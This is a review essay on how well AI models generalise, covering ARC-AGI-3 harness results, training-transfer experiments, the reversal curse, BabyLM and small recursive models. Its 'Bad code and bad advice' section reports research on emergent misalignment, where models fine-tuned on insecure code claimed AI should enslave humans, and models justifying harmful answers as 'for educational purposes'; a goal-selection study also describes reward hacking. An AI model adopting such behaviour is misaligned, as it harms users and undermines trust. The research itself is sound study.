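One of the games, labelled tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to discover how to move and where the exit might be, then learn how fights with the guards work, and eventually predict where the patrols will go. Each game has several levels, and players can use what they learn on one level in the next. People see the games on a screen, while models receive each frame as text.

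ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how its number of actions compares with the baseline, so a model that finishes a level by trying every control in every order scores badly. Harder levels count for more than introductory ones.

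ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that some people can solve each game, since a game qualified for the test if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. A typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of the public games that the average human tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but a score of 100% would clearly be much better than an ordinary player's.

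The models' scores rose quickly. All the scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness and from games that the foundation does not publish.

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

ARC Prize also tested Astra with a different harness, and published that score, 99.9%, on the same day as the 62.7%.

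### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that controls a model's input at each turn of a test, its memory and the tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The other harness, Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It carries the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, which OpenAI calls compaction.

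OpenAI had looked into this in July, puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat commercial video games but did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each move, with less and less of its early play to go on. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. The card-sorting models had a similar problem when they couldn't write down their conclusions.

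ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rough cost, standard harness | Rough cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
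| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did far better with OpenAI's harness and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning turned off, there should be little private reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit probably came from a fuller record of the game.

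### Which comparison is fair?

When OpenAI released Astra, many reports compared its score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that these scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large increase.

People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so comparing them with a model in the standard harness puts the model under a restriction they didn't have. The Provider Adapter is closer to a person's situation in this respect, but it still differs because a model can keep a long and exact record of its moves, while the human testers had nothing to write on.

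Chollet accepts both kinds of test, within limits. According to the news site The Decoder, he said that a harness must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but that a company may use general settings available to all its customers. He acknowledged that models might then run under unequal conditions, but thought this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

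Other companies have also raised scores by changing the harness. According to TNW, Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% with the same model and its own harness. A company's figure isn't directly comparable to the official ones if it used the public games, because developers can study those for as long as they like while building their software. But if both claims hold up, Opus 5 could do much better than its official score, and part of Astra's lead over it comes from taking better notes.

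### Why did the scores rise?

One explanation is that models have become better at learning new tasks. The best evidence is that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that the strongest models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. It had expected models to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually solved a game.

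Astra's notes also suggest that it worked out how the games operate. It invented a shorthand for objects, positions and plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for three changes to a mechanism with coloured arms. These notes would be hard to write without a fairly accurate idea of what each control did. The harness carried the notes forward, so they could influence Astra's later moves.

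Another explanation is that developers trained their models on similar games. An experiment by Cognizant's researchers suggests how much such practice can help. They trained a small transformer with 75 million parameters only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, about as many as much larger models, but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles look the same in both tests, so the model had evidently learned a good deal about one set of rules and much less about working out rules in general.

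No such experiment exists for the large models, because companies don't publish what they train on. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 did so much better than its predecessors, and The Decoder suggests targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible reasons. Anyone can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games online, and a company could easily write thousands more like them. Each hidden game would still be new to a model trained on these, though the kind of game would be familiar. Chollet also requires that a test be new to the developers, which became harder to achieve once ARC Prize had made the format public.

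Astra's efficiency can't show which of these explanations is right, because someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games would also need few actions in the next one. Counting actions measures only the experience a player gains during the test, not the priors that Chollet's formula also includes. The human baseline has the same problem, since some testers had presumably played many more video games than others.

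If Astra had become much better at learning in general, one might expect gains on many kinds of work. TNW reports that it scored 61 on a broad index from Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, and that it improved on some tasks but got worse on others, including scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. This is some evidence that the improvement was narrower. However, most such tests measure skills that models have already practised, so a model could become better at learning new games without scoring higher on these tests.

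A third explanation is that models search through huge numbers of possibilities at great expense. Search does work on some grid puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network, which searches for a short set of rules to reproduce the examples. They report that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. That is well below the leading models' scores, but it means some of these puzzles can be solved without a language model or a large budget.

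In the games, searching by trial and error uses up actions, which lowers the score. A model can still search in its reasoning or write a program to do the searching. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote tools for each game, including one for planning routes through the tu93 maze and another for predicting the patrols. With these tools, Astra played an unfamiliar game well, but people in the human tests had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results separately.

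Astra's best standard run cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 2,000 attempts by people. But the standard run with no reasoning cost nearly twice as much as the one with maximum reasoning and scored much lower, probably because a model that reasons before moving wastes fewer moves. The Provider Adapter runs cost even less and scored higher. A bigger budget for search is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.

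The first two explanations may both be right. Practice on many similar games could teach a model how to explore, form a theory and test it, just as Lake and Baroni's network learned how to learn a new small language by practising on many others. That skill might not extend much beyond games of this kind. To find out, researchers would have to give the model a task in a quite different format before developers had time to train for it.

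### How ARC Prize and its critics read the result

ARC Prize calls Astra's results "a noticeable step-function change" and believes they are meaningful progress towards generalisation. It doesn't claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation points out that its games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite end, unlike most real-world problems.

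OpenAI was less cautious. According to TNW, it declared the AGI era based on the 99.9% result. OpenAI also changed several figures in its announcement of Astra after publishing it. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised this as "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation. He said scores often shift in the last hours before a release because the model and the test settings are still changing.

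The charge of benchmaxxing has limited force against the ARC-AGI-3 score in particular, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published the results for every level of effort. With the Provider Adapter, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, so picking the best level makes a difference of only about three percentage points. The choice of harness makes a difference of 37 points, which a reader who saw only the 99.9% would not have known.

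### Choosing what to learn

Each ARC-AGI-3 game has a hidden goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied what players do when they can choose their own goals. They compared 175 people with five models in a game about brewing potions. On each turn, players chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. There were 12 possible sequences for the shorter recipes and 24 for the longer ones. Some recipes contained others, so solving one potion could help with another.

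After some practice, players had 144 turns to brew whichever potions they liked. The researchers then gave them a surprise test on all six potions, and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. Nobody had promised the participants a reward for learning the recipes.

People tended to work through the potions one by one and then rehearse the recipes in cycles. They were right on 40% of their turns during the game and on 64% of the test questions about the six potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people during the game but much worse on the test, because they mostly kept brewing potions they had already solved. A player who brewed only one potion could be right on almost every turn but would finish knowing just one of the six recipes.

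Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, got nearly everything right in the test, came close to people on the new potions and, like them, cycled through its goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly throughout, but improved greatly when the researchers turned the potions into acrobatic moves and kept everything else the same. A fifth model, Centaur, whose developers trained it on psychology experiments to imitate people, also did badly and matched people's choices poorly.

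Molinaro and colleagues call the habit of repeating a solved potion "reward hacking", which means collecting rewards in a way that defeats their purpose. That seems a little harsh, because nobody had told the models about the test, and a player who assumes that the aim is to brew potions successfully has no reason to try a harder one. However, the people explored even though they had no more reason to than the models did. The people and the models differed less in their ability to learn than in how they used it when nobody had set a task.

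The models had little opportunity to deliberate in the main experiment, where GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step improved their play and narrowed the gap between game and test for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but did not make GPT-5's choice of potions more like people's. Telling the models to act as human participants also had little effect. Many people tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, which meant they didn't have to remember which combinations had failed. None of the models did this, but the difference may not matter, because they had a written record of every attempt and so had less need to.

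The researchers also stress that people varied a great deal, while runs of the same model played much alike. This is partly because fifty runs of one model are more like one person playing fifty times, forgetting each game before the next, than like fifty people. The lack of variation would still matter to anyone who uses a model to stand in for a whole population, or to decide what many different people should learn.

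### Recognising a cat made of crosses

People and models can also differ on tasks that need no exploration or planning. In September 2026, researchers at New York University, led by Mugihiko Kato and a senior colleague named He, reported how well people and more than 200 neural networks recognised altered pictures. According to the Swiss site cash.ch, the researchers started with 240 pictures of everyday things in 48 categories. They turned some into black silhouettes, kept only the surface pattern of others, such as an animal's fur, and filled others with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but removed its outline.

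None of the networks reproduced people's pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. When the outline was the only clue, the networks did consistently worse than people. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still easily name a cat or a butterfly, but most networks failed completely and gave answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "window screen".

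Those answers make sense if the network is using a heuristic. In ordinary photographs, texture is a good guide to what something is, since anything covered in fur is probably an animal. A network that relies on texture will do well until an object's texture doesn't match its shape. People seem to rely more on overall shape, so crosses inside a cat's outline don't distract them much.

The task was probably less new to the people than to the networks. Most people have seen shadows, road signs and drawings all their lives, while the networks had mostly learned from photographs. The odd answers also resemble the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. This suggests that many of these networks could only choose from a fixed list of labels and couldn't have answered "a cat made of crosses". Networks trained on pictures together with text were more like people overall,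 but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted the overall shape or left it as the only clue.

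## Experiments with more training, reinforcement learning and other architectures

The networks that mistook a cat made of crosses for a crossword puzzle differed in size, training data and design, so researchers can't tell from their scores which of these would make a network more like people. To find out, they have to change one and keep the others the same, which is difficult with large models.

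### Does practice in mathematics help elsewhere?

After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been pre-trained. They trained one copy with each method on the same mathematics problems, giving the supervised copy correct solutions written by a larger model. They then tested both copies on other subjects.

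| Average score | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The 51.0 is the average of the four scores in the paper, which prints 60.0 by mistake.)

Both copies improved at reasoning outside mathematics, but the supervised copy became much worse at everyday tasks. When writing a resignation email, it chose 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are better suited to a hard calculation. The copy trained by reinforcement learning chose only 14 such tokens.

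This experiment doesn't isolate the training method, because one copy learned from a larger model's solutions and the other from its own attempts. The supervised copy may also have had too little training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got a similar result when they trained the same model on 20,480 mathematics solutions once. When they went through the solutions eight times, scores in other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Graduate-level science rose from 44.1% to 63.3% and coding from 37.5% to 55.1%. The method and the examples stayed the same, so the amount of training made the difference.

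In one comparison, training eight times on 2,500 solutions even gave a better score on the science questions (59.9%) than training once on about 20,000 (46.8%), with the same amount of computation. In Raventós's experiments with house prices, repeating the same few cities had made small models worse at new ones. But those models were learning from scratch, whereas Qwen3 had already been trained on a great deal of text and was learning to write solutions in a long, unfamiliar style.

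Ren and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 2. The solutions the models trained on included failed attempts and checks. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 44.1% to 53.0% on the science questions, although the game contains no science. The model had apparently learned to check its work and go back after a mistake. InternLM2.5-20B, an older and weaker model with more parameters, improved only from 20.9% to 25.3% on the science questions and hardly at all in mathematics, so the benefit doesn't depend on size alone.

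Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found another way the usual comparison is unfair. Reinforcement learning in their experiments used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised training normally uses one correct solution. Supervised models trained on one solution per problem did worse outside mathematics than the model trained by reinforcement learning. When supervised training used as many attempts as reinforcement learning had, about 138,000 including failed ones, it did about as well. It did better still with a mixture of 90% attempts from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model.

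That mixture came mostly from a model already improved by reinforcement learning. The result therefore shows that supervised training can pass on what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, but not that a model could have learned the same things from supervised training alone.

Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods used in the solutions and found 138, many of them rare. Larger sets of solutions covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them. The extra solutions gave the models more strategies, or "tools" in Gigerenzer's terms, but the experiment didn't test whether the models also became better at choosing among them.

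Some of the apparent transfer is probably better formatting. One of Hou's supervised models scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would score about 10%. Ignorance alone could hardly produce a score that far below chance, so the model most likely failed to give its answers in a form the scoring program could read. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7% on the same test, and at least part of its lead must come from giving answers the program could read. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related finding that just ten examples with corrupted content can substantially improve a model's reasoning scores.

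### Which subjects benefit from others

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same reinforcement learning method to train copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from a different subject. The logic problems were about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The table gives the improvement on each test in percentage points.

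| Subject practised | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model improved almost as much at mathematics after practising knights-and-knaves puzzles as after practising mathematics. Its performance on logic and on puzzles improved much more after practice in the same domain than after practice in others. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so almost any practice could bring out this ability, but had seen few logic problems and had to learn to solve them through practice.

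In the science column, the model's score rose from about 10% to 19.6% after training on mathematics. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, since the test offers four options. The model had probably learned to answer in the right form, and the rise is no evidence that it knew or understood more science.

An earlier experiment with six subjects found the same pattern in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, report that models improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other subjects, but mostly needed direct training to improve at logic, predicting what a program does and reading tables. Training on all six subjects together worked as well as training on each one alone, or better, with the same number of examples per subject.

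Training on harder problems can also narrow what a model learns. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model mainly on difficult mathematics instead of a mix of easy and difficult problems, its score rose from 15.8% to 21.7% on competition questions but fell from 82.3% to 73.1% on a simple programming test.

The order of subjects also matters. Yang's model scored 40.8% on science when it was trained on mathematics first and science second, but only 25.4% when it was trained in the reverse order. Students who take up algebra after chemistry may forget some chemistry too, but usually not as much.

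These results fit Sutskever's claim about poor generalisation better than they fit Amodei's hopes. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) likewise found that improvements from reinforcement learning carried over between mathematics and code, but it found little evidence that they carried over to less structured subjects. Amodei could fairly reply that six subjects are very few, and nobody has published a comparable experiment with hundreds of subjects and a leading model.

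### Bad code and bad advice

Training on a narrow task can have broad effects when it brings out something the model has already learned. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no explanation. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

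A model trained on secure code did not become broadly malicious, so fine-tuning on code in general wasn't the cause. The researchers also trained a model on exactly the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. That model did not become broadly malicious either. Because only the reason for writing the code had changed, the researchers suggest that a model learns something about the intentions behind the answers it is trained to give.

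Even training on lists of numbers can have this effect. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. Many of the numbers it produced had bad associations, such as 666. They then trained a new model on the sequences, leaving out the instruction. It too gave malicious answers on a broad range of subjects, mostly when the questions had a format like the one in training.

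It was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1. This suggests more capable models generalise further from the same examples, but the models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

This kind of transfer may be so strong because the model has little to learn. Its pre-training text includes plenty of villains, so a few thousand examples may be enough to make it write like one. But a model trained on text with few knights-and-knaves problems has to learn how to solve them. If this explanation is right, it is much the same as the one Yang and colleagues give for mathematics, and how far training generalises depends heavily on what the model learned in pre-training.

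Ordinary training in reasoning can also have unwanted effects. Ren's models became more likely to give harmful answers after training on mathematics. In some cases, they first wrote that the request must be "for educational purposes". The increase was much smaller in models trained on the same solutions without the long reasoning.

### The same fact in the prompt and in the weights

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can usually say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often can't. Models fine-tuned on invented facts of the form "A is B" failed when a question required "B is A".

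Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether this depends on where the fact is stored. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts about invented celebrities, either in the prompt or by training them into its weights. With the facts in the prompt, the model chose the right name nearly every time. After training, it was almost always wrong, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers in the training data. The model family and the facts were the same, so the difference comes from how the model takes in the information.

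A plausible reason is that training strengthens a prediction in one direction. Each time the model reads the sentence about Barrington, the algorithm changes the weights so that her name makes the film's title more likely, but this need not make her name more likely when the title comes first. When the sentence is in the prompt, attention heads can copy from either half.

Fine-tuned models don't always fail on reversals. In a larger set of connected facts about invented animals, they did better than chance. Other sentences in the training data may have helped. If a model has learned both that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can use the wings as a clue that eagles are birds. Models given facts in the prompt still struggled when they had been told only which group a new animal belonged to and had to infer the rest.

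Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. They had a model read the facts in its prompt and write down what followed from them, including the reversals, then added this text to the training data. Models fine-tuned on the expanded data did as well as models with the facts in their prompts, and sometimes better. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues had earlier reduced the problem by training models on text in both directions (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024).

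People seem to do something similar without being told. In Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, 72 people and three language models learned a made-up ranking of five famous Americans, such as Einstein and Elvis Presley, by chess ability. The training statements compared only neighbours in the ranking, but the test covered every pair, in both orders.

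People needed about ten repetitions to get 90% of the training statements right, and fine-tuned models needed 35. In the test, people scored 86% to 90%, depending on how far the ranking differed from what one would expect, and fine-tuned models averaged 73% to 79%. The models remembered the training statements perfectly but were at chance when the names came in the opposite order.

Most of the successful learners said they had the whole ranking in mind during the test. They answered faster and were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others, who had remembered separate statements. A model with all the statements in its prompt learned them almost at once but still generalised less well than people. When the researchers gave one model the finished ranking, its answers were almost perfect, so it could use a ranking that it hadn't worked out for itself.

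This comparison slightly favours people, since the researchers excluded 18 participants who hadn't learned the training statements well enough. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and a model trained for extended reasoning might well write out the ranking for itself. But that ranking would be in the model's prompt, and would be lost at the end of the conversation unless someone stored it or trained the model on it.

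### Learning from as few words as a child

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Alibaba says it trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. At roughly three words to every four tokens, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish how much text they train their leading models on.

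Words are only part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much as the text that trains a large language model. On this count, a child isn't learning from less data at all. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and blind children learn to talk without it, so sight can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

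The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, tests how well a language model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants can vary the model's design and training method, but may use at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the smaller category. The best models in the first round, which used an architecture called LTG-BERT, beat some models trained on trillions of words.

In the 2025 BabyLM Challenge, the winner on standard language tests in the 10-million-word category was a model that learned by filling in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Its designers changed which words to hide as training went on. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), which describes these results, reports that other strong entries combined both methods. The organisers found that new training objectives and architectures tended to do best (Charpentier,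 Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). Because entrants usually changed several things at once, the rankings don't isolate the effect of any single change.

The challenge has made it hard to argue that a network needs trillions of words to learn grammar. It provides weaker evidence about learning new tasks, because many of its tests check only whether a model scores a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical one. A model could do that perfectly and still be unable to follow the rules of a card game. Entrants may also train their models on the same text ten times, while no child hears every sentence that often.

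### Small models that revise their answers

Some researchers think a better architecture could greatly reduce the need for scale. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters. Its design, inspired by the brain, connects a network that updates slowly and is meant for planning with one that updates quickly and is meant for details. The team reported that it scored about 40% on the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, more than some large language models of the time.

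ARC Prize tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, and then examined how much its different parts contributed. Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. The model's less publicised ability to feed its answer back into itself and revise it several times mattered much more. The first revision alone raised the score by 13 points.

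Training on some puzzles also did surprisingly little to help the model solve others. Its designers had trained it on hundreds of ARC puzzles, including the worked examples, but not the solutions, for the puzzles in the test. When ARC Prize trained it only on the test puzzles' examples, its score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of its success came from practising on those examples. These experiments also showed that the hierarchy that gave the model its name was one of its less important parts.

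In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung simplified the design further with her Tiny Recursive Model, a single two-layer network with about 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, updates the notes several times, revises the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

After training on only 1,000 very hard Sudoku puzzles, her model solved 87% of the test puzzles, compared with 55% for the hierarchical model. Going back to two networks reduced this to 82%, and using four layers instead of two reduced it to 80%, probably because a larger network can memorise so few examples more easily. These comparisons isolate the changes to the architecture well, and the smaller, simpler design performed best.

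But the model trained on Sudoku can do only Sudoku, and mazes require a separate model. These experiments show that repeated revision helps a network find answers within one kind of problem. Language models that write out their reasoning can also revise a draft. The leading ones now do far better than either small model on the same grid puzzles, though they use vastly more training and computation.

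### Building in a selector

Another approach is to give a model separate modules for different kinds of thinking and a router that chooses between them. To build the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of a small language model into four modules, for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They based the modules on brain networks, using Duncan's multiple-demand network for logic. They first used a small set of examples to train each module in its speciality, then trained the model further so that the router learned which module to use for each token.

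Switching off the logic module made the model much worse at mathematics, so the modules had specialised. The model matched or outperformed comparable models without specialised modules, which suggests that the modules did no harm and may have helped a little. This isn't strong evidence that brain-like modules improve generalisation, because the designers chose the specialities and supplied examples of each, so the model didn't have to discover them. Its router also picks a module for each token rather than a method for each problem.

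OpenAI tried a selector on a much larger scale with GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT used a router to send each request either to a fast model or to a slower one with extended reasoning, depending on how hard the request seemed and whether the user had asked the model to think. OpenAI trained the router partly on when users switched models themselves. The router broke down shortly after the launch, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5 seemed "way dumber" as a result. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped using the router for people on its free plan, who then got the fast model unless they chose otherwise.

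In terms of rational metareasoning, the router predicts whether a better answer is worth the extra time. It sets only the amount of reasoning, so the slower model still has to find a method. OpenAI hasn't published a test that isolates the router's effect, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) gave models knights-and-knaves problems and told them to use one of four strategies, such as assuming that someone is a knight and looking for a contradiction. Without these instructions, Microsoft's Phi-4 used that strategy in 88% of a sample of answers and got 47.2% of the problems right. Telling it which strategy to use barely changed its score, which ranged from 45.1% to 49.0%. But at least one of the four instructions led to the right answer on 82.9% of the problems. The researchers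 conclude that the model could do far better if it chose the best strategy for each problem.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers. The model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so four attempts have a better chance of including a right one even if the strategy never changes. If each attempt had a 47% chance of success and they were independent, at least one would be right

1 − 0.53⁴ ≈ 92%

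of the time, which is more than the researchers found. To show that different problems need different strategies, they would have to compare four strategies with four attempts at the same one. The model also followed some instructions poorly, using the strategy it had been given in only 55% of answers in one case.

The researchers then had the model try all four strategies and picked one answer afterwards, for example by majority vote. This generally improved accuracy, but the model didn't have to choose a strategy in advance, which is how people avoid the effort of solving every problem in four ways.

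### LeCun's case for a different design

LeCun believes that scaling language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta to found a company that works on an alternative. One of his arguments is about errors. If every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right only 0.7% of the time.

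LeCun's argument was more convincing when models answered straight away, because the formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models with extended reasoning often do recover. Ren and colleagues found that correct answers contained more checking as training went on, and their best model solved 95% of a standard set of mathematics problems with long solutions.

His other main argument is that people and animals know how the world will respond to their actions, and that text is a poor way to learn this. He wants a system to learn a "world model" from video and use it to plan. In training, the system predicts a summary of a hidden part of a video instead of every pixel. This lets it predict that a tree will still be there without having to predict how each leaf will move. His 2022 proposal also includes a "configurator", which would adjust the other parts of the system to suit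 the task. This is close to strategy selection, but he left open how the configurator would learn to do it.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a partial test of these ideas. Researchers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings. It could then plan how to pick up and move objects with robot arms in two laboratories, without training in either. This transfer is impressive given so little robot data, but it supports LeCun's combined proposals more than it supports a new architecture. The system differs from a language model in its data, training objective and use of planning, but its network is also a transformer.

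The best reply to LeCun's arguments is the progress language models have made since, especially the steep rise in their scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. LeCun could answer that the models receive these games as text, and that a kitchen is much less predictable than a game. The scores are good evidence that a language model can learn how an unfamiliar game responds to its actions, but we can't tell from them whether scale, new training or changes to the network made this possible.

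## Correlations between skills, and performance at work

Training experiments can show what caused a change in a model, but most use small models and only a few subjects. For the leading models, much of the evidence comes from comparing their scores on many tests and observing them at work. Researchers don't control how these models or jobs differ, so more than one explanation usually fits the results.

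### Finding a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explains this. Factor analysis, which grew out of his idea, summarises scores on many tests with a few underlying numbers.

| Model | History | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
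| Small 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Small 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Small 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Large 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Large 2 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Large 3 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Large 4 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. Here every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.8. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, looks for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. When all *n* tests have the same positive correlation *r* with each other, they get equal weights, and the sum's share of the variation is

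(1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With these three tests, that is 2.6 ÷ 3, or 87%. A single number describes each model fairly well, but it doesn't necessarily measure general ability.

But among models of the same size, the correlation between any two of the three skills is 0. For example, of the two small models that are good at history, one is good at mathematics and the other is bad at it. The share of the variance that the common factor explains therefore falls to a third, the lowest possible with three tests. The common factor exists only because the large models score higher on all three.

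### The factor in real models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, against the usual 40% to 50% in people.

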